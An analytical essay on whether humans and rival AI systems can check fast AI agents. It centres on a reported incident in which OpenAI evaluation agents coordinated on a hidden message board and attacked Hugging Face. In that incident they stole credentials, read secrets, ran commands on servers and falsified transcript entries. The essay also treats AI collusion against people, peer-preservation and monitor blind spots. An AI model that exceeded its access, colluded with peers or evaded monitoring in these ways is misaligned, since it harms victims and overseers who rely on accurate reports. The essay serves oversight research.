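The agents exchanged messages much more slowly than they can write them. In one exchange, judging by the message timestamps, an agent asked a question at 17:04 and got an answer at 17:10. Other replies took hours. At six minutes a round, the agents could complete about 540 rounds before they obtained any data from Hugging Face, but only five in the, say, half an hour that an attentive person might need to respond.

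The volume was much harder to keep up with. The board received about ten messages and files a minute on average, and each agent also left a long record of its own. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that most failed, but the agents quickly replaced each failed approach with another. Nobody could have read all this as it happened, but since the agents were not meant to communicate at all, a single message would have been reason enough to stop them and investigate.

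### The people's clock

OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble on three occasions before the attack.

| Date | What they noticed | What they understood | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage were unaware of the board | OpenAI describes no response |
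| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to agents that were using a message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the software service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service | They rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of credentials | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the next day to the attack | They began stopping the evaluation after five and a half hours |

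Faster reading would not have helped in May or June. In May, the delay came from poor internal communication. In June, people received an alert two weeks before the break-in, investigated it and found the message board, but then made the wrong decision.

In July the responders acted quickly. They opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and had a rebuilt service running by 01:16 the next morning. The rebuild closed one route that the agents had used and, as a side effect, erased their message board. But OpenAI had not yet understood what the board and the unauthorised internet access implied. Agents were online again soon after midnight on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new board, smaller than the main one that came later.

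The response on 19 July gives the best idea of how long people need to respond to an alert. The alert arrived at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. They read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This happened two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a team that stopped the evaluation within half an hour would have prevented it, but the actual response came almost three hours too late.

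Responding to the alert therefore took less than six of the 259 hours, or about 2 per cent, between the start of the main board and the decision to stop the evaluation. For the rest of that time, OpenAI's responders did not know what the agents were doing. The company already had software that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

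OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If the break-in is dated from the first disclosure of data on 11 July, the alert would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, about five hours before any agent shared working credentials for Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate itself, after using the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The monitors may do less well on behaviour nobody has seen before.

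An alert also helps only if people act on it, and on 27 June they did not. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

People working at ordinary speed could therefore have avoided most of the delay in this incident if monitoring had been better and responsibilities clearer. That might not be true of a faster attack. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run on the simulated Zero Energy network took slightly less time than OpenAI's responders needed on 19 July.

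### Why the agents did not stop one another

The agents were much better placed than OpenAI's staff to notice the attack. They could read each other's plans on the board and object within minutes. Many recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Even so, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board around the height of the attack joined in. Speed and information were not enough for this group to check itself, because few agents wanted to oppose the others.

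The 90 per cent figure covers only agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and some of them took part only briefly. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. The figure therefore does not show how a typical agent would respond if another agent invited it to join an attack.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 joined to get information about the scoring program or access to it. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group, although the wider record contains many examples of agents setting back their own task to do so. Agents that share a goal have little reason to restrain each other, no matter how well they can see what the others are doing.

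A few agents did refuse. One concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A second kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI also found agents that read the board and didn't take part, and some that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. This last group came closest to acting as a check on the others, but the attack continued.

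Objections to particular tactics worked better. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access and invited the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent complied. The objector was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and obtained the first internal data. It objected to the email after breaking into a company's servers, so an agent's objection to one action is weak evidence of what else it will accept.

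Agents could also talk each other out of their doubts. One paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which had no authority over it, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

In another case, an agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it within about 40 seconds, and nobody did. If other agents needed several minutes to read a message and reply, they had no real chance to object. Speed gaps can therefore also exist within a group of fast agents.

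None of the agents warned a human. In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, including one that asked the other agents for urgent containment after finding a private key in a log. A clear reporting channel might have helped the agents that saw no easy way to report, but not those that thought reporting was outside their task.

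The agents were also too alike to be a good test of how independent peers behave. About 95 per cent were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had similar problems, since 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The high rate of participation is therefore an example of correlated behaviour as well as collusion, with several hundred agents closer to repeating one decision than to making separate judgements.

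The agents also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In a later test, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The incident is good evidence that peer checks can fail among similar agents with a shared motive to cheat. It is much weaker evidence about agents from different developers, or agents whose owners have told them to watch for misconduct.

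### What an outside organisation could do

Hugging Face was independent of OpenAI in the ways that mattered most, because it wanted to protect its systems, kept its own records and could block access without asking anyone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its security software, which uses language models to separate real threats from everyday noise, first flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's alert. This is the strongest evidence in the incident that having several independent organisations makes people safer, since Hugging Face noticed the agents even though OpenAI had failed to watch them.

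The company also used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Having a choice of models from different developers therefore helped the defender.

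The agents obtained the first internal data on a Saturday morning, and Hugging Face did not cut them off until Monday, up to 58 hours later. By then they had run commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Software had shortened the time needed to notice and understand the attack, but someone still had to be available to act. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

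The attack had also lost much of its strength before Hugging Face intervened. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, all 11 agents identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these runs, but they do not know why. Some agents continued until the following day, and the last action that Hugging Face recovered took place at 14:14 that day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The incident therefore cannot show how well the company would have coped if all the agents had kept going.

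Hugging Face also could not stop the agents themselves. It could only lock them out of its own systems, and OpenAI did not yet know that its agents needed to be stopped. The agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. An independent pole can defend itself by locking agents out, but other potential victims remain exposed until the agents' owner acts.

Identifying who was responsible took even longer. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).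 Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

Each company held part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker by comparing what they had. Rival governments would find this much harder, because a government that asked the victim to revoke stolen credentials would be admitting that it had them. The agents had also worked through a computer that an uninvolved customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. As with the Slammer worm, striking back at the apparent source could therefore have hit another victim.

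Public authorities moved more slowly than either company. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August, six weeks after the attack ended. The investigation may change how companies supervise their agents, but it came too late to limit the damage at Hugging Face.

The incident is only a partial test of a multipolar world. All the attacking agents belonged to one company, OpenAI. Hugging Face had no reason to see OpenAI as an enemy and did not send agents to retaliate. The attack is therefore evidence about whether an independent organisation can detect and contain another's agents, but not about whether the agents of two hostile sides would settle into a balance or escalate.

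### How reliable the record is

Wijk and colleagues could not read most of the evidence themselves. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, with about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Its summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive.

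GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were all small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

Other checks support the main findings. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to agents whose transcripts they had. They also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. In tests, these times were usually correct to within a minute, although a few were wrong by hours. Errors of that size hardly matter for delays measured in days, and the times of the break-in come from OpenAI's own event log.

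The evidence about the human side of the incident is weaker. OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the inquiry would not cover OpenAI's own investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards or the agents' activity after 13 July. The account of why the staff responded as they did in May, June and July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

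## Whether AI systems can check one another at machine speed

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could read one another's plans within minutes, but few of them objected. Nearly all were copies of one model with the same goal. Defenders of a multipolar world instead imagine systems from different developers, working for owners who distrust each other. In that scenario, if one company's agents misbehaved, another's would notice and respond just as fast, so human slowness would matter much less.

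### The case for mutual checks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that people could get reliable answers from extremely capable AI systems without trusting any one of them. Drexler's essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) describes how to organise this. Several models compete to propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry out the steps, and further systems monitor the work and report to people. A deceptive model would have to get its plan past critics whose task is to expose it.

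In its book *Gaming the Future*, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, expects a variety of AI systems to reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution, as long as they deal with people and each other by voluntary agreement.

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, tentatively concludes that several superintelligent systems would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 90 per cent chance that it does not share them. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side. Even the rest might want people as allies, as large states court small ones when they build coalitions. But a world with several systems also carries a danger of its own, since people could become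 casualties of a long war among them.

For AI systems to protect people by checking one another, five things have to be true:

1. The systems have different aims.
2. They can observe one another in time to act.
3. Each gains by opposing or reporting an abuse.
4. They do not strike a bargain at people's expense.
5. Each still answers to people.

AI systems can still observe one another at machine speed, because the observers are software too. But that speed also makes it easier for the systems to reach a bargain before people can object, and harder for people to hold them to account.

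### Different aims and similar judgement

Rival owners will usually give their agents conflicting goals, which can make even identical models work against each other, as in Anthropic's translation experiment. But different goals don't make agents see a situation differently, and a check also fails if the watcher misses the same problem as the agent it is checking.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 how alike such copies can be. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, over half built either a program that simulates rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another,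 those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Another of the experiments produced a more serious problem than a duplicate name. Agents had to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Every agent would have gained if the others had sent fewer requests, but none could make them do so, and their competition added to the congestion. Ten programs at that rate would send 2.4 million requests in a little over two hours, so an overseer who checked the queue twice a day could easily miss the whole episode.

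Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. How similar they are depends on whether models from different developers make different mistakes.

### Why ten checkers may be worth little more than one

Suppose a checker misses one abuse in ten. If ten checkers fail independently, all ten will miss only one abuse in ten billion. If they are copies that fail on exactly the same cases, all ten will miss one abuse in ten, which is no better than a single checker.

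Most groups will fall somewhere between. Suppose 5 per cent of abuses exploit a blind spot that all the checkers share. Each checker misses the other abuses independently, at a rate of 5.26 per cent, so that its overall miss rate is still 10 per cent. The probability that all n checkers miss an abuse is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526^n

| Checkers | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, with a shared blind spot | All miss it, if identical |
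|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 5.00% | 10% |

With a shared blind spot, the second checker nearly halves the risk, and the next eight together reduce it by about a quarter of a percentage point. The table's figures also apply only if abuses arise at random. An agent that can test its plans on the same checkers will look for one that exploits the blind spot, and once it finds one, all ten checkers will miss it every time. A fast agent can test many plans before a person looks at any of them.

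Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models share mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. They convert a group of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Their main group consisted of five small open models, each with two styles of instruction. The correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, which here is 4.9. A thousand judges with this correlation would therefore still be worth fewer than five.

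More capable models were more accurate, but shared more of their remaining errors. On one test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each judged 91 to 93 per cent of pairs correctly. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

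Adding five small open models to the six leading ones took the group from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90 per cent to 91.5 per cent. But the three models from different companies did better than either group, at 93.3 per cent, so the most independent group was not the most accurate. An owner who wants to catch ordinary mistakes might choose those three, while one who fears an attacker searching for a common weakness has more reason to choose the mixed group.

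Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Comparing these two models' answers would therefore almost never have exposed an error on those questions.

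A different kind of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative to language models for grading work, and found that their errors were also correlated with those of language models. The paper cautions that two models are too few to draw conclusions about decision models in general.

All three studies tested models on answering questions and grading. Rivals' agents would instead be looking for misconduct, with their own information and a reason to search hard. Their errors may well be less correlated than those of judges who all read the same text. Still, the results show that the number of companies is a poor measure of the number of independent checks.

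The same arithmetic weakens the argument that relies on a tenth of AI systems sharing human values. If each of 20 systems has an independent 10 per cent chance of sharing them, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. If all 20 learned from similar data by similar methods, they may all turn out well or all turn out badly, and that probability could be close to 10 per cent. People would also have to work out which systems shared their values.

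### Watching and reporting

AI systems can examine one another's work far faster than people can. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and review each other's findings, and a separate agent ruled on each finding. Agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, compared with 41 for agents running on Opus 4.8. The quality of the agents doing the checking therefore matters as well as their number. However, these agents had full access to the code. A rival's agents would hide their plans, so outsiders would mostly see only their actions.

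AI systems that monitor others also have to recognise false information. In another test, an agent made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could notice contradictions. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time however often the source lied, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent as the lies became more frequent.

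Most groups did much worse when the right answer depended on a fact that only one member knew. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The shared evidence favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option in about 85 per cent of cases, compared with only 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right. This is a serious weakness for mutual checks, because at first only one system may be able to see an abuse.

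An agent that sees an abuse still needs a reason to report it, and none of the agents in the July attack warned a human. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model tested sometimes disobeyed its instructions in order to protect another model, although nobody had asked it to. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper, argues that artificial agents should be able to break confidentiality to protect the public.

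Owners and market operators could also reward agents for reporting one another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a bounty for any agent that flags another's suspicious behaviour, paid once an overseer has verified the report. Suppose collusion earns an agent $100 an hour more than honest competition would, and its dealings last two hours on average. A bounty of more than $200 would then make reporting worthwhile, if the agent counts the bounty as a gain. The paper also describes shadow agents, which don't trade and whose only goal is to detect collusion by watching prices and messages.

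Having more agents makes it more likely that at least one will report collusion, if the agents decide independently. If each of 20 colluding agents has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the others, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. If the 20 are copies that all reach the same decision, the chance is 5 per cent.

Human verification can become a bottleneck. If shadow agents examine a million transactions a day and wrongly flag one in a thousand, they will produce 1,000 false reports a day. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need almost 17 hours to clear them. Another AI system could sort the reports first, but it might share a blind spot with the system that wrote them. The reports don't need to be perfect to deter collusion, since agents may hold back merely because they expect somebody to look.

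Even an accurate warning protects a pole only if the pole can defend itself before an attack succeeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race in which the leading system tries to disempower all the others for good as soon as it can. Only one pole is left if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second system's development trails the leader's. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three, and the lag is 15 days. The second system is then safe after 18 days, and both survive. If faster AI cuts the attack and defence times to a tenth while the lag stays at 15 days, the attack comes on the third day, before the second system has even begun its defence. Speed can therefore destroy a multipolar world although it helps both sides equally. The lag may shrink as well, if faster AI also helps the follower catch up, and the leader may have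 good reasons not to attack. The model leaves these out, so it is more useful for comparing cases than for predicting how many systems will remain.

### Bargains that leave people out

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the best-known objection to mutual checks. It argues that in a world with humanity and 20 superintelligent systems with different goals, the natural result is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". The systems could reason about each other's code well enough to rely on each other's promises, which people could not do. For example, one AI system designs microscopic machines and a second checks the designs. The designer commits to sharing half its gains with any checker that approves a dangerous design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it benefits from approving the design, even though the two systems have entirely different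 goals.

Two AI systems with different goals can still both gain by colluding against people. Suppose the systems and the people they serve divide 100 units of some resource, with 60 going to people and 20 to each system. If the systems exclude people and split everything equally, each gets 50. If they fight over it instead, and the fight destroys 40 units and is equally likely to go either way, each can expect only 30. Both do best by making a deal with each other. They would have nothing to gain from a deal only if their goals were exactly opposed.

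Once people are out of the way, however, either system may turn on the other. If a betrayed system gets nothing, the deal beats the 20 units it already has only if the other system is more than 40 per cent likely to keep its promise. A system that doubts the promise does better to leave people in place, because their laws and institutions also restrain its rival. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI systems can make promises to each other that they cannot make to people.

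There are reasons to doubt that AI systems will soon be able to check one another. Rival owners keep their models' internals secret, and a system could show one program to its partner and run another. Yudkowsky also stresses that present AI systems consist of enormous tables of numbers whose workings nobody understands, and another AI system would have difficulty understanding them too. Some of these difficulties are compatible with the objection, because each system needs only a good estimate of how the other will behave. A more capable system may be able to make such an estimate, but nobody has shown how capable it would need to be.

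AI systems can strike smaller bargains by simpler means. Today's agents have kept prices high without exchanging messages, and have negotiated truces that disregarded their users' instructions.

Drexler replies in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion depends on conditions designers can control. It is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely and meet repeatedly, and harder among many different ones with restricted contact, especially if a single defector can expose the rest. The table compares these conditions in Drexler's design with those likely among rival poles.

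| Condition | In Drexler's design | Among agents of rival poles |
|---|---|---|
| How many must collude | All of them, since one critic can expose the rest | Perhaps only the few strongest |
| Similarity | Different training, goals and roles | Different owners, but often the same blind spots |
| Communication | A few channels that designers chose | Wide, because the agents trade and negotiate |
| Repetition | Single decisions, with no memory of earlier ones | Constant dealings, with many visible moves |
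| Knowledge of the situation | Only what each task requires | Broad |

Agents of rival poles meet most of the conditions that help collusion. Drexler's argument gives good reason to think that one careful owner can build a team of systems that do not collude. It applies much less to the agents of several owners, because nobody designs that group as a whole. Drexler considers the restrictions practical and often useful in their own right, for example because a system without memory gives more stable results. But an agent without memory cannot build a relationship with a customer, so a company under competitive pressure may decide against using one.

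The speed gap makes a bargain between agents harder to prevent. At 36 seconds a round, two agents can exchange a hundred offers and counteroffers in an hour. A person who needs half an hour to respond can take part in two of those rounds. This can exclude people even if neither agent is hostile. If waiting for a person delays every deal by half an hour, owners will tell their agents to wait less often, and the terms will increasingly reflect what the agents could agree on by themselves.

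### Attention and the number of poles

Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about whether having more rivals makes conflict less likely. Part of Deutsch and Singer's case for multipolarity was that a government has limited attention and needs to concentrate on a rival to enter an arms race or prepare a war. With two poles, each can give the other its full attention. With five, each rival gets a quarter on average, and with 11, a tenth. They also expected shifting alliances to help, since an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next. In their model, however, even a multipolar system eventually destroys itself, though more slowly than one with two tightly organised blocs.

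Kenneth Waltz made the opposite case the same year in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), using the Cold War as his main example. The United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, which deterred both from attacking, and each was strong enough to restrain its allies. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, American pressure made them withdraw. Waltz agreed that more poles divide attention but thought this made war more likely, because governments that watch many rivals are more likely to misjudge one of them. Waltz (2000) added that coalitions make this worse because their strength and cohesion are hard to estimate.

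*Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) tested both views against the record of the major powers from 1816 to 1965 and found partial support for each. When two states held most of the power, the wars that broke out were smaller. When alliances formed two hostile camps, wars were more likely in the twentieth century, though apparently not in the nineteenth. Even five equally powerful states can form two camps. AI systems could do the same if, for example, a dozen governments rented their agents from two companies. The study covers few major wars, and none of those states could react within seconds, so its findings offer little guidance on how agents that act that quickly would behave.

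Both sides of the debate assumed that attention is scarce, but an owner of AI agents can add more by running more copies. Suppose each pole has 20 analysts and assigns 1,000 copies of an agent to every rival.

| Poles | Pairs of rivals | Analysts per rival | Agent copies per rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 55 | 2 | 1,000 |

The agents watch the eleventh pole as closely as the second, so adding poles no longer slows their reactions, which was the benefit Deutsch and Singer hoped for. In Richardson's equations for arms races, extra poles then shorten the time people have to restrain an escalation. Human analysts still have less time for each rival as poles are added, so they are more likely to misjudge what a rival government intends, which is the danger Waltz feared.

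This is too pessimistic if agents report what they notice to people. A thousand copies of an agent could track a rival's forces more accurately than any team of analysts and reduce the miscalculations that worried Waltz. They would be more dangerous if they had authority to respond to everything they noticed. Computing power also costs money, and a pole without enough of it will still have to choose which rivals to watch.

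### A balance that excludes people

A world of AI systems could be stable in Deutsch and Singer's sense, with no dominant power and no large-scale war, even after people had lost control of all of the systems.

In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explained how people could lose their influence without a coup. Running a huge company or seizing a government has always required thousands of people, who could refuse to cooperate. Once AI systems do the work, a small group no longer needs their consent. Elections and courts could continue while the important decisions were made elsewhere. Hadshar doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI. She proposes giving legislatures, courts and journalists access to the best systems, so that governments and companies are not the only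 ones with them. This would create checks within each pole, which a balance between poles cannot provide.

Mutual checks may even add to the problem by making people depend on the systems that do the checking. Cotra, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, compares AI defences to police cars, which the police need because criminals have cars. In time, every country's military could depend completely on AI to protect it from the others. If one company's systems, such as Claude, became far better than the rest, people might have to rely on those systems for protection against the same systems. Keeping several companies' systems about equally capable would avoid this, but Planned Obsolescence points out that a closer race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe.

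How much control a government keeps over its defensive agents depends on whether it can safely switch them off. Suppose officials suspect that their agents have begun to cooperate with a rival's, and need to switch their own off for an hour to find out. If the rival's fastest attack takes five hours, as the fastest one on the simulated Zero Energy network did, the officials can do this at little risk. If an attack takes five minutes, the inspection would leave the country exposed. The officials could still legally switch the agents off, but they will probably leave them running. The rival government faces the same choice, so the balance between the two could last for years without either finding out what its agents had agreed.

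## Automatic stops, speed limits and the race to be faster

A government that is afraid to switch off its defensive agents for an hour will also hesitate to make them wait for a person's approval. Companies face a milder version of this problem whenever a competitor's agents might close a deal first. Each owner may then remove people from fast decisions, even if all owners would be better off if none did.

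### Why owners take people out of fast decisions

Suppose that a pole gains 2 if it is faster than its rival, that the slower rival loses 2, and that a pole which removes its people from fast decisions loses 1 through extra accidents. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

| | B keeps its people | B removes them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its people | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A removes them | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

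This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each pole does better by 1 if it removes its people, whatever the other does. Both therefore remove them, and each loses 1 without becoming faster than the other.

The race starts whenever a pole gains more from being faster than it loses from accidents. Each pole counts only the losses it bears itself. If an accident causes a loss of 3 but customers and bystanders bear 2 of it, the poles' results stay as they are in the table, while the total loss when both remove their people rises from 2 to 6.

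Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can keep to an agreement if each quickly sees when the other breaks it. But if they agree to have people approve their decisions, neither can easily tell from outside whether the other really does so. An army can switch an air-defence battery to automatic without moving any equipment, and a company can say that a human is in the loop even if its reviewers approve everything in five seconds.

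Stock markets have had a race like this for about 20 years. In 2010 the company Spread Networks opened a fibre-optic cable between Chicago and the New York area that cost about $300 million and cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links were soon faster. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examined one source of profit from this speed. E-mini futures trade in Chicago, and a large fund that tracks the same share index trades near New York. When the price moves in one place, the first trader to reach the other can still deal at the old price. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, yet the profit on each hardly changed. Faster equipment determined who got the money, about $75 million a year for this one pair, but did not reduce the amount.

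For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) obtained the messages traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including attempts that came too late. Traders raced for the typical large company's shares about once a minute, and races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second. These races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. Racing cost investors about $5 per $100,000 traded, which came to roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

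This is strong evidence that competitors will pay for speed even when their rivals do the same and cancel out the advantage. It is weaker evidence about safety, because no person could have made these decisions anyway. The race is also unusually fierce because the first trader takes the whole prize. If a customer instead collects offers for a day before choosing, an agent that answers within a second gains nothing over one that waits for its manager. The advantage of acting first depends partly on the market's rules, which can be changed.

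### Batch auctions and deliberate delays

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges instead collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry them out together at a single price. These frequent batch auctions run on a fixed schedule, so nobody has to recognise an emergency. A trader who is 100 millionths of a second faster than a rival benefits only when news arrives in the last 100 millionths of a second before an auction, which is 0.1 per cent of each interval. Otherwise both traders' orders arrive in time, and the one with the better price wins.

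A marketplace for AI agents could use longer intervals. Suppose a person needs one minute to approve an offer and the marketplace decides between offers every ten minutes. Skipping the approval helps only when news arrives in the last minute before a decision, so the advantage of speed in the payoff table drops from 2 to about 0.2. That is less than the loss from accidents, so both owners do better if they keep a person approving offers.

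Batch auctions held every tenth of a second remove the reason to race but would not stop a crash, because they give nobody time to intervene. Exchanges also have little reason to adopt them. Budish, Lee and Shim pointed out in later work that exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data to the traders who are racing. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds for years, then moved to continuous trading in March 2020.

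A deliberate delay looks similar but may not end the race to be faster. If an exchange holds every order for one second, the trader who sent an order first is still first. The delay helps only if somebody can act during it. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 61 kilometres of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. During that time it updates certain orders that are already waiting, so that fast traders cannot take them at an outdated price. A delay for AI agents would likewise help if a monitor or a person could cancel the action before it took effect.

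When only one venue introduces a delay, it may shift the harm to other venues. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began to hold most incoming orders for one to three milliseconds, which gave traders with offers on Alpha time to withdraw them. Chen, Foley and colleagues found that the delay protected those traders but worsened conditions on Canada's other exchanges.

### Halts and price bands

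Circuit breakers limit the damage from the race to be faster without slowing the race itself. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent it stops for the rest of the day. Individual shares also have price bands. A large company's shares can normally trade only within 5 per cent of their average price over the previous five minutes, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Both rules depend only on prices, so they work before anyone understands what has happened.

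The market-wide halt has worked without obvious harm. It stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the index did not go on to fall 13 per cent on any of them. Nobody knows how prices would have moved without it, which is also true of the five-second halt in the 2010 flash crash.

Price bands did worse on 24 August 2015. After heavy falls in Asia, American shares opened about 5 per cent lower. That was too little for a market-wide halt, but the bands stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund owns a collection of shares, and its price normally stays close to theirs because dealers trade on any difference. With many shares halted, dealers could not tell what the funds were worth, and many stopped trading them. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell 26 per cent, about five times as much as the index. Some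 halts began because prices were recovering too quickly. The exchanges later changed how they set the bands and how they restart trading.

The same thing could happen to a company that stops its agents one at a time. If it stops only the agents that track inventory, its purchasing agents will keep placing orders based on outdated figures.

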